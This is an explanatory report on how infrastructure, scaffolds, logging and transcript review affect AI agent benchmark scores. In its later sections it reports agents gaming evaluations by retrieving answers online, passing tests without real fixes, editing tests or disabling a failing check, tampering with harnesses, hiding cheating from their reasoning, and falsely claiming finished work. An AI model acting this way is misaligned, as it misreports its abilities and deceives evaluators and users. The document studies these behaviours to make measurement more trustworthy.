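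Memory limits affect comparisons between models because models differ in the approach they try first, as they did on the `bn-fit-modify` task. A model that writes the mathematics itself scores better under a tight limit than one that installs large libraries, but this advantage disappears when memory is plentiful. Both settings are legitimate tests, but readers need to know which one the tester used to interpret the score.

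The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems 10 times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The effect was in the same direction for other Claude models, but its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models.

### Calibrating the limits

Anthropic recommends that every task specify a guaranteed allocation and a higher kill limit. A tester can choose the kill limit as follows:

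1. Guarantee each container the resources that the task specifies.
2. Run the same agent on all tasks at several kill limits, starting from the guaranteed amount.
3. Compare the infrastructure error rate and the score at each limit.
4. Choose a limit that removes most of the errors but keeps the score within noise of the score at the guaranteed amount.
5. Report both values with the results.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specified amount meets these conditions, since it removes about two thirds of the errors. Other benchmarks will need a different multiple. Step 4 is the weak point, because almost any difference will be within noise in a small experiment. The tester should first decide how large a difference would matter, then do enough runs to detect it.

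Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method in August 2026. While testing the previous version, contributors had found that agents failed some tasks because the budget was too small for the work. They noticed this only when they looked at agents' behavior across the whole set, according to Snorkel AI. The maintainers then ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and chose settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, according to Terminal-Bench's release announcement.

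Anthropic's rule keeps the score close to its value under strict limits, so agents still have a reason to use resources sparingly. This suits a claim about what an agent can do on a machine of a stated size. Version 4.0's settings keep the score close to what agents achieve with plentiful resources, which suits a claim about what an agent can do at all.

Even with the generous settings, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the cap on output tokens. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not enabled a higher output cap that might have helped, so Sonnet's score may be too low.

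The maintainers required new runs and gave the release a new major version number because the resources had changed. If only the grader had changed, they could have regraded the saved results.

### Gaps of less than 3 points

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. This is because scores varied by just under 2 points across the moderate resource settings, and ordinary statistical uncertainty adds another 1 to 2 points.

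The threshold is a rule of thumb drawn mainly from one benchmark, and a larger gap can still come from the test setup or from chance. Removing the memory limit can add 6 points to a score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The threshold's allowance for chance is also too small for many leaderboard entries. An agent that passes 60% of its runs, with five runs on each of 89 tasks, has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 4.5 points, even if all the runs are independent.

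### Time limits

In September 2025 Terminal-Bench withdrew the score of OB-1, an agent that had appeared to take first place. Its developer, OpenBlock Labs, had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allowed 5 minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the change lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on 3. It took a resubmission under the correct limits, in which OB-1 again came first, to show that the extra time had not decided its rank.

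A report should also state what happens when time runs out. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the harness stops the agent shortly before 50 minutes and grades whatever patch exists. Dan and colleagues found that 78 of the runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit and 65 of those still passed. If the harness had counted every timeout as a failure, Gemini's score would have fallen from 94.9% to about 85%.

Timed-out runs do much worse on Terminal-Bench, where Buchanan and colleagues report that 11.8% of them pass. An agent may run out of time while testing a bug fix that is already complete, but a half-configured server usually fails. Timeouts were the main way the weakest agents failed, so their scores partly measure speed.

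Speed in turn depends on the tester's equipment. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites a 1.22-fold slowdown when several sandboxes share processors instead of having their own. If a whole run slowed by that factor, a 45-minute run would take about 55 minutes and miss a 50-minute limit. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic has not measured this effect but suggests spreading runs over several days.

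Extending a time limit can show whether it affected the results. Liu and Han had given OpenCode 96 minutes per task with the model Qwen3.8-27B, but had given Claude Code ten hours. They reran OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks with the ten-hour limit. Timeouts fell from 12 to none, but passes rose only from 31 to 32 of 89 scored runs, so the shorter limit had hardly lowered OpenCode's pass rate.

Testers also differ in how they treat infrastructure errors. Liu and Han remove the affected runs from the total, while Vats and Golev count them as unsolved. If an agent passes a hypothetical 50% of all runs and 5.8% of the runs crash, removing the crashed runs raises its score to 53%. Removal is fair only when the crash had nothing to do with the agent's choices. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, explicitly excludes runs interrupted by model API failures but scores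 runs in which the agent used up the memory. It also states the processor model, the range of cores and memory, and the eight-hour limit, which is the level of detail another tester needs.

### Token limits and instructions

A cap on the length of a single response can end a run early, which probably explains part of why OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B in Liu and Han's comparison. OpenCode cuts a response off at 32,000 tokens and does not ask the model to continue. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. Claude Code's cap cut off responses in 52 runs, but it prompts the model to continue, and only one run ended at the cap. Raising OpenCode's cap to 131,000 tokens on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 of 146 runs, although chance could also produce a change of that size (p = 0.076).

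A token cap on the whole run can separate scaffolds that otherwise score almost the same. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which three scaffolds passed between 82.7% and 82.9% of tasks, and counted every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's pass rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Claude Code typically used the fewest tokens and mini-SWE-agent the most. The agents did not know about the cap and might have used fewer tokens if they had. Still, when a cap cuts off many runs, the score largely measures how many tokens the agent uses.

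Testers can check whether a budget is large enough by saving the agent's work at intervals. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests repairs of security flaws, gave agents up to $25 per task and saved a patch at every $5. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold solved 59.2% of tasks by $5 and 61.5% by $15, with no further gain, so $15 was enough for this agent. The check matters most for a claim that an agent cannot do a task, since the agent may have failed only because its budget was too small.

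The report should also include the instructions given to the agent. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has given agents the time limit for each task, which lets them plan their time. Instructions on how to build and test a project can matter even more. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), they raised one pass rate for C and C++ repairs by 20 points.

### The same model in different scaffolds

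Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. With Qwen, Goose passed 48% of tasks, and OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK each passed 50%. With MiniMax, Goose passed 38% and the other two each passed 46%. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, and the intervals for the smaller gaps include zero.

Token use differed far more. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although it took only slightly more turns. Vats and Golev calculated tokens per solved task by dividing all the tokens used, including those from failed runs, by the number of solved tasks.

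That ratio is doubtful because Goose reports its tokens differently from the other two scaffolds. Its figures with Qwen imply about 750 tokens per turn, but Liu and Han found that even mini-SWE-agent sends more than 800 tokens of fixed text with every step, in addition to the conversation. Goose's total may therefore leave out text that it sends again on each turn. Vats and Golev say that differences in token counting may contribute to the ratio, but they consider the ratio robust. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which count tokens the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

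Liu and Han's cost figures are a more reliable guide. With some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. A solved task with that model cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in pass rate.

Dan and colleagues made a larger comparison on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, with these pass rates:

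| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) | Spread (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

They calculate that the choice of scaffold explains 0.3% of the variation in whether a run passes, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest is variation from one run to the next. The 0.3% is an average over three models and is weak evidence of how much the scaffold matters for any one of them, since Inkling loses 7.5 points in the wrong scaffold. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also pass so many of these tasks that no scaffold could improve their scores by much.

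### A gap of 36 points on ARC-AGI-3

The scaffold had a much larger effect outside coding, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for one model in two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from it.

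| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores in the two scaffolds, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run scored 36 points higher than the Standard run and cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Reasoning effort has a large effect on scores in the Standard scaffold and almost none in Provider Adapter, so a tester who varied only the effort would reach opposite conclusions about its value depending on the scaffold.

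In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions, and 38.3% with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on. OpenAI argues that tests should use these two settings because its models are trained with them and its products use them. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the settings matter.

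ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and it now publishes both scores with labels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports confused the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, while the gain from Sol to Astra in the Standard scaffold is 55 points.

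None of the coding comparisons above produced a gap this large between complete scaffolds. One likely reason is that a coding agent's work stays in files it can reread, so the agent loses less when the scaffold discards some of its reasoning.

### One common scaffold or each model's best

A ranking of models tested in one scaffold holds only for that scaffold, because the scaffold may favour some models. If it discards reasoning or cuts off long responses, it puts models that depend on them at a disadvantage. Before comparing scores, the tester should look for runs that ended because of the scaffold. If OpenCode fails to continue a response, that is a real fault in OpenCode as a product, but a comparison of models should not count it against the model.

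Equal settings do not guarantee equal treatment either. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Effort labels are also not comparable across providers, since "high" may mean more computation from one than from another.

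Running each model in its best scaffold supports a claim about what each complete system can do. A gap between systems then partly reflects the work that went into building and tuning their scaffolds. In Dan and colleagues' main results, for example, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, led Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent by 1.9 points, and the scaffolds could account for much of that lead. On 391 easier SWE-bench Verified tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

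A tester who has the resources should run both designs and publish the scores separately, as ARC Prize does. If the same model leads both in the common scaffold and when each model uses its best scaffold, its lead does not depend on the choice of design. If the order changes, the report should name the scaffold with every claim about which model is better. It should also give the scaffold's version, because popular scaffolds are updated more than twice a day and a later tester may be running different software.

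## Recording each run

A good record of a run lets someone who wasn't involved see what the agent received and did, repeat the grading, and dispute the verdict. They can rarely repeat the run itself, because models respond differently each time and providers withdraw old ones. For example, Mistral retired its Magistral models in 2026 and now redirects requests for them to newer models, according to *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework.

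Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task's instructions, the scaffold's configuration and any system prompt for the model. Execution is the loop of model outputs, tool calls and results. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. They also mark whether the benchmark, the scaffold or the model produced each item, because an agent's instructions often come from all three and can be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

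The scheme has no separate place for exact software versions or for changes that a run leaves on the machine. A record that someone must check months later needs both. Adding them makes five groups of fields: identity, conditions, events, state and verdict.

### A filled-in record

This record describes the invented run on the Matplotlib task, with further invented details.

| Group | Field | Entry |
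|---|---|---|
| Identity | Task and image | Matplotlib `subplots` task, version 1.2; image digest `sha256:4be1…` |
| | Model | `example-model-2026-08-12`, requested and returned |
| | Reasoning effort | High, requested and sent |
| | Software | Scaffold 2.3.0; evaluation harness 1.8.1, no uncommitted changes |
| Conditions | Prompts and tools | Full text of every prompt; command line only |
| | Network | The model's address only |
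| | Memory | 4 GB guaranteed; kill limit 12 GB |
| | Limits | 50 minutes; 2 million tokens |
| Events | Steps | 9 model outputs and 8 commands with complete results, each with a time |
| | Errors | Step 3: the model request timed out, and a retry succeeded |
| | Sandbox log | Step 7: one blocked request to a package registry |
| | End | The agent stopped after 6 minutes |
| State | Repository | One changed condition in `gridspec.py`; patch saved |
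| | Elsewhere | A script in `/tmp`; new compiled Python files; no processes left running |
| Verdict | Tests | First grading: 39 of 40 passed, and one ran out of memory. Second grading: 40 of 40. Full output saved |
| | Status | Valid pass, changed from infrastructure error by reviewer 2 after the second grading |

If a later run of the same agent failed this task, nobody could tell without the first record's identity fields whether the agent or the task had changed. The conditions show that the agent could not look up the fix online, and the events show that it traced the error instead of copying an answer from the sandbox. The second grading would have been impossible without the saved patch. Without the history of the verdict, a reader who found the first test output would see that someone had changed a failure to a pass, but not why.

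### Exact versions and settings

Some model names, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, refer to whichever version is newest, so the record should include both the name the tester requested and the name the provider returned.

The record should include reasoning effort even if the tester doesn't set it. According to UK AISI, the default is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a comparison at the defaults runs the two models at different effort levels. A model can also run at a different level from the one the tester requested. Inspect converts "max" to "high" for Gemini 4 Argon, which has no level above high. Passing "none" to Opus 5.5 leaves its reasoning on. DeepSeek's servers currently run low-effort requests to V4 Pro at high effort, which a tester might notice only from the number of reasoning tokens. The record should also include whether the scaffold returns the model's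 earlier reasoning to it, which was one of the two settings that raised OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

A commit number identifies the evaluation code only if nobody has edited the files since that commit. Inspect therefore records both the commit number and whether there were uncommitted changes, according to UK AISI's log format reference, *inspect_ai.log*. If an operator changes a limit while runs are in progress, the log records the change with the operator's name and the time. Without that entry, a reader could mistake a run with a raised token limit for one under the original limit.

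The tester should save the full assembled prompt that the model received, with a hash of its exact bytes. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) used agents' event logs to reconstruct the inputs of 18 GitHub Copilot CLI runs, then hashed those inputs. This let them show that every run used the same task file, container image and CLI version, and that the agent ended each run itself.

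The record should also include what the agent knows about its situation. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cybench in which the agents knew they were solving security tasks but were not told in the prompt that this was an evaluation.

### Complete events

Logs should contain tool results in full, because nobody knows in advance which part will matter. For example, AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and its error messages showed the full path of the evaluation's files. The path included a folder called `benchmark`, which revealed to the model that it was being tested. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later and might never have done so if the logs had cut error messages short.

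Full logs can reach several gigabytes, but much of that is repetition, because each request to the model contains the conversation so far. If each of a run's 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, saving every request in full takes about 5 million tokens, while saving each message once takes 100,000. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that storing repeated messages once, together with better compression, made logs of benchmarks such as SWE-bench about ten times smaller. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A tester who may have to prove exactly what the provider received late in a run should save every raw request and response.

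Timing data helps distinguish a slow agent from a slow server. Inspect records both the total duration of a run and its working time, which excludes most of the time spent waiting for retries and rate limits. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before analysing transcripts. The tester should still archive those runs so that others can check how many crashed and whether the agent caused the crashes.

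An agent's transcript contains its commands and what they printed, but a script can contact a website without printing anything. The sandbox should therefore keep its own log. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* describes one for the company's OpenShell sandbox. The log covers network connections, processes, configuration changes and decisions about file access.

The software that records runs has bugs too. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect lists fixes for sandbox events that disappeared from logs and for agent commands that could bypass the transcript. If the record includes the harness version, a later reader can tell whether such a bug might have affected the run.

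### The finished work and the verdict

The tester should save the agent's finished work even when the grade seems conclusive. Ma and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for Angular, a framework for web interfaces. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run these tests while they worked but could not read the test code. Eleven of those 12 runs passed at least 221 tests.

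The saved code showed problems that a log of only scores and closing messages would have hidden. In 7 of the 11 runs, the demonstration page contained its own version of at least one function that belonged in the library, such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused versions and repeated the relevant tests, the results did not change. One agent reported a finished table with sorting and selection, but it had put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and created no library.

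Regrading a SWE-bench task requires only the patch, as long as the image and tests still exist. Regrading a Terminal-Bench task may require a saved copy of the whole container.

Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because the grading can be wrong. For tests, the log should include the output of each test, not just the total. If a language model judges the work, the log should include the model's version, full prompt and reply. Corrections should be added without erasing the earlier verdict. When someone edits a score in Inspect, the log keeps the old value and records the editor's name and reason. A reviewer can also mark a run as invalid, and the log records who did so and why. The final status usually depends on reading the transcript, so the log should name the person or program that decided it.

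### Log formats

Inspect's log has fields for most of this information, but the tester has to add some of it.

| Group | What Inspect's log holds | What the tester may have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Task version, model, package versions, code commit | Image digest; version of a scaffold installed separately |
| Conditions | Limits on time, tokens and cost, with later changes | Network policy and memory limits, unless the sandbox's configuration file sets them |
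| Events | Messages, tool calls, errors, retries, switches to another model | Most raw model requests; the sandbox's own log |
| State | Values that the evaluation code chose to store | Snapshots of files, packages and processes |
| Verdict | Scores and their edits, invalidations and reasons | Output of each test, if the grader does not save it |

UK AISI also provides a command that extracts the configuration from a log, so another tester can start a run with the same settings. The tester still can't rerun a model that the provider has retired.

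Harbor, a framework that can run Terminal-Bench-style tasks, uses a different format. Its *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* specifies a JSON file that holds messages, tool calls and the environment's responses. According to Transluce, a research organisation, Harbor also saves each run's configuration and result, along with separate folders for the agent and the grader. Transluce's log-reading tool, Docent, can import these records.

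The Go project's code for reading ATIF describes the format as a solution to competing log formats. Kirgis and colleagues see some value in the current variety, because the field might otherwise settle on a poor format too early, but they consider it crucial that tools can exchange logs. Anyone who converts a log should keep the original, since the new format may lack some of the original's fields.

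### Reasoning that the provider withholds

Kirgis and colleagues consider the model's reasoning especially important because its intentions often appear there before it acts, but many providers don't release it. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and many of its models return no reasoning text by default. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said that a different model writes the summary and that customers who need the full text should contact the sales team.

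Some providers also send an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the application returns with its next request, according to *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). A log can therefore contain reasoning that only the provider can read. Saving these blocks takes few resources, and a provider might agree to check them in a dispute.

The loss matters most when a model may have remembered the answer. An outside tester who saw only a summary of GPT-5.2's reasoning could have concluded that the model worked out the requirement, when it had recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter.

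Withheld reasoning also distorts comparisons between models. If one model's reasoning is fully readable and another's is summarised, a search for signs of cheating may find more in the first even if both behave alike. The record should state whether the reasoning is complete, summarised or missing. Comparisons of how often models cheat should rely on evidence available for all of them, such as commands and network connections. If a provider offers summaries, the tester should request them before the run, because they can't be added to the record afterwards.

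### Publishing transcripts

Public logs let users assess how the history leak affected SWE-bench's leaderboard. If the benchmark had published only scores, someone would have had to rerun every agent, which would have been impossible for any that were no longer available.

Publishing transcripts also puts solutions on the web. The transcript of a successful run contains a working patch, and the test output may reveal hidden tests. Both can lead to training contamination and answer leakage. SWE-bench transcripts expose few new answers because the fixes were public before the benchmark existed, but for a hand-written or private task, the transcript may be the first public copy of the solution.

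CAISI gives evaluators three options:

| What the evaluator shares | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | Any run, including for faults that nobody knew about at the time | Every task may become public |
| Transcripts for a representative subset of tasks | Whether a fault is common | Rare faults may not appear |
| Configurations and the method of reviewing transcripts | Whether the test conditions were fair | Outsiders must trust the verdicts |

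The second option keeps the remaining tasks private, but a small sample can easily miss rare copying. If an agent copied the answer in 1% of its runs and the evaluator published 50 runs chosen at random, there would be a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them showed copying. CAISI suggests the third option for evaluators who cannot share transcripts because of commercial secrets or a private benchmark.

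Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers should release logs by default when they launch a model. If secrecy or privacy is a concern, they recommend removing sensitive details and giving access only to independent evaluators. This is a sensible compromise for private tasks, because an evaluator can dispute a verdict without putting the answers online. If the developer also publishes a fingerprint of each log with the scores, an evaluator who gets access later can confirm that nobody has altered the files. The case for releasing everything is much stronger for tasks whose answers are already public.

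### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. With each score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what they did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part.

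OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro fall short of this norm. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its label for each task. Testers who saved their own results on Pro therefore cannot use the audit to exclude the broken tasks and recompute their scores. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of known faults for each benchmark, because such findings are now scattered across blog posts, papers and social media.

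Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that the model scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gain reflects better programming, faulty grading or leaked answers.

Most items in Ganhotra's audit trail describe the benchmark, but runs on a well-documented benchmark can still be invalid. Leaderboards should therefore require run records as well as the audit trail. A company that must keep its tasks private could give both to an outside evaluator, who would publish a verdict for each task under a code number.

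## Reading transcripts and deciding which passes count

A pass does not show whether the agent worked out the fix or copied it. A tester who wants to claim that an agent can repair software has to read the transcripts, then decide how to treat any invalid passes.

### Three objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues call this examination log analysis and argue that no claim about an agent's capability is credible without it. A score can be too low or too high, and readers can't tell from the score alone. For example, a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks lowered the measured performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Readers also can't tell from a score whether a failed run did harm. An agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same grade as one that fails after deleting a branch of the repository.

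Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis will still be needed with better benchmarks, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. The repair of SWE-Bench Pro supports them, since reading failed runs flagged 39 tasks that the earlier check had missed. Still, once a transcript has exposed a fault, repairing the task is better than filtering its runs indefinitely.

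Another objection is that only outcomes matter. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a shortcut may not work elsewhere, and that testers can judge whether a success would carry over only by studying behaviour across many runs. This reply is convincing for a published benchmark, but less so for a company that tests a product in the environment where it will use it, because a shortcut that works in the test may keep working there.

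The third objection is that log analysis has errors of its own. It usually relies on a language model, or judge, to read the transcripts, and the judge must be evaluated too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, but the judges they used made many mistakes. A better answer is that testers can measure a judge's errors and correct for them. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that log analysis costs less than more runs, which is plausible because an agent's requests repeat the conversation at every step, while a judge can read it once.

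### Four principles and a case study

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles:

1. Decide what the analysis must establish, because this determines how much proof it needs.
2. Check that the logs contain the necessary evidence. A judge that has not seen the full instructions cannot tell whether an agent broke them.
3. Write a rubric, a set of written rules for assigning labels, and compare the resulting labels with human ones on runs that did not shape the rubric.
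4. Relate the labels to the outcomes. If agents cheat almost only in runs they fail, cheating has not raised the score much.

They applied the principles to the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with 13 models. They measured the share of tasks that each agent passed in all five attempts. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models judged whether failed runs deserved to pass, and people then checked every task.

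Half of the 50 tasks were defective. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing them raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original benchmark had understated the agents' reliability by nearly half.

The rubric covered only failed runs, so this correction would miss undeserved passes like those of Zhu and colleagues' idle agent. The 40.0% may still include some.

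In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the transcripts showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

### From a question to labelled runs

The first step is to define the behaviour precisely enough that two readers would give a run the same label. For example, "the agent cheated" is too vague, but a reader can check whether the agent opened the developers' fix and whether its patch reproduces that fix.

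Next, the tester reads a sample of transcripts by hand. Dubois and colleagues recommend including both passes and failures, with runs of different lengths. They also suggest looking for suspicious patterns, such as a pass in very few steps or an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. Some transcripts need a full reading, while for others the beginning and end may be enough.

The tester can then write a scanner, which is a program or language model that labels transcripts. Dubois and colleagues first searched Cybench transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to find refusals. This missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways, so they gave a language model a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They found that a language model scanner sometimes starts solving the task itself, so its prompt must say clearly that its job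 is to grade. They also advise giving the scanner the intended solution and requiring it to cite the messages that support its label.

A scanner should examine the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. CyberScoop quotes UK AISI's finding that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. Long transcripts are another difficulty. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited Cybench runs and found that their judge overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a simple pattern search that flagged anything suspicious, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and sent unresolved cases to a person.

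Before using the scanner's labels, the tester compares them with labels from people who have not seen the scanner's output. The sample must include runs that the scanner did not flag, or the tester cannot find the cases it missed. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 found 92% of the defective tasks, but only 66% of its flags were correct. Relying on GPT-5 alone would have removed 12 sound tasks. Both percentages may be too high, because people checked the tasks after the models had produced their labels. Human labels are also imperfect, since a separate team at Amazon agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

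Scanners do better on simpler questions. For refusals, Dubois and colleagues report that 99% of labels were correct in a check of 400 samples. After reviewing the mistakes, they reworded one category. A tester who does this should label new runs for the final check, because the earlier ones have influenced the rubric.

The last two steps are to apply the scanner to every run and to compare outcomes with and without the behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, does this for training runs of a coding model. The pass rate was 60% overall, 72% when the agent had retrieved a copy of the solution, and 41% when it had tampered with the evaluation harness. Retrieval may well have raised the score, although the comparison alone cannot prove it. Agents may resort to tampering on tasks they are already failing, so the low pass rate does not show that tampering causes failure.

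### Correcting the scanner's count

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of invalid passes and correctly clears 95% of valid ones, so it wrongly flags 5%. It flags 12% of an agent's passes (all invented numbers). The Rogan–Gladen correction, used earlier for graders, gives the true rate:

true rate = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.2%

Out of 1,000 passes, about 82 are invalid. The scanner flags 74 of them and misses 8. It also flags 46 of the 918 valid passes, so only 74 of its 120 flags (62%) are correct. If a person reviews every flag, the false alarms disappear but the 8 missed cases remain, so an audit that confirms each case by hand still gives a lower bound on the number of invalid passes.

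The share of correct flags depends on how common the behaviour is. In a validation set with equal numbers of valid and invalid passes, 95% of this scanner's flags would be correct, but the share in the real data would be very different. To estimate that share, a tester should measure how often the scanner is right on each kind of pass, then apply the formula.

The corrected rate can still be very uncertain. If the 5% false-alarm rate came from 5 mistakes on 100 valid passes, its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The true rate of invalid passes would be about 11% at the low end of that interval and about 1% at the high end. When invalid passes are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can account for most of the flags, so it is worth labelling many valid passes to estimate that rate precisely.

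### CAISI's audits and its definition of cheating

Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what it should measure and how it works, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, their term for answer leakage, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the grader without doing the task. CAISI searched its old logs for both, and people confirmed each successful case:

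| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Found newer code containing the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Produced the required effect without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These averages hide large differences between models and tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini accounted for all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, or 1% of its 498 runs. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, which points to faults in those tasks more than to a tendency of one model. CAISI also found far more attempts than successes. On Cybench, all 14 models whose guesses it reports guessed an answer at least once, but no guess was right. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect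 because the harness restores them before grading.

The definition does not depend on whether the model meant to cheat. In one case, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check instead. It may have treated this as an acceptable fix, but the pass is not evidence that it can fix the bug. NIST explains that the evaluator's intent determines whether a measurement is valid, and that a model's willingness to violate a user's wishes is a separate question.

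UK AISI uses a narrower definition, under which a model cheats if it leaves the task's stated scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Looking up a fix online, when neither the scope nor the rules exclude it, is cheating under CAISI's definition but not under UK AISI's. The narrower definition suits a study of whether models obey rules. CAISI's definition is the right one for deciding which passes support a capability claim, although "invalid pass" is a fairer name than "cheating" when nobody told the agent what it could not do.

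### Three cheating rates for one benchmark

Published audits of Cybench report cheating rates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%. The 3.4% figure comes from an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite.

| Audit | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes with an answer found online | All runs, on 40 tasks | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | Passes that used published solutions or overwrote tests | 464 passes | 3.4% |
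| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating | 210 passes, on 23 medium-difficulty tasks | 37.1% |

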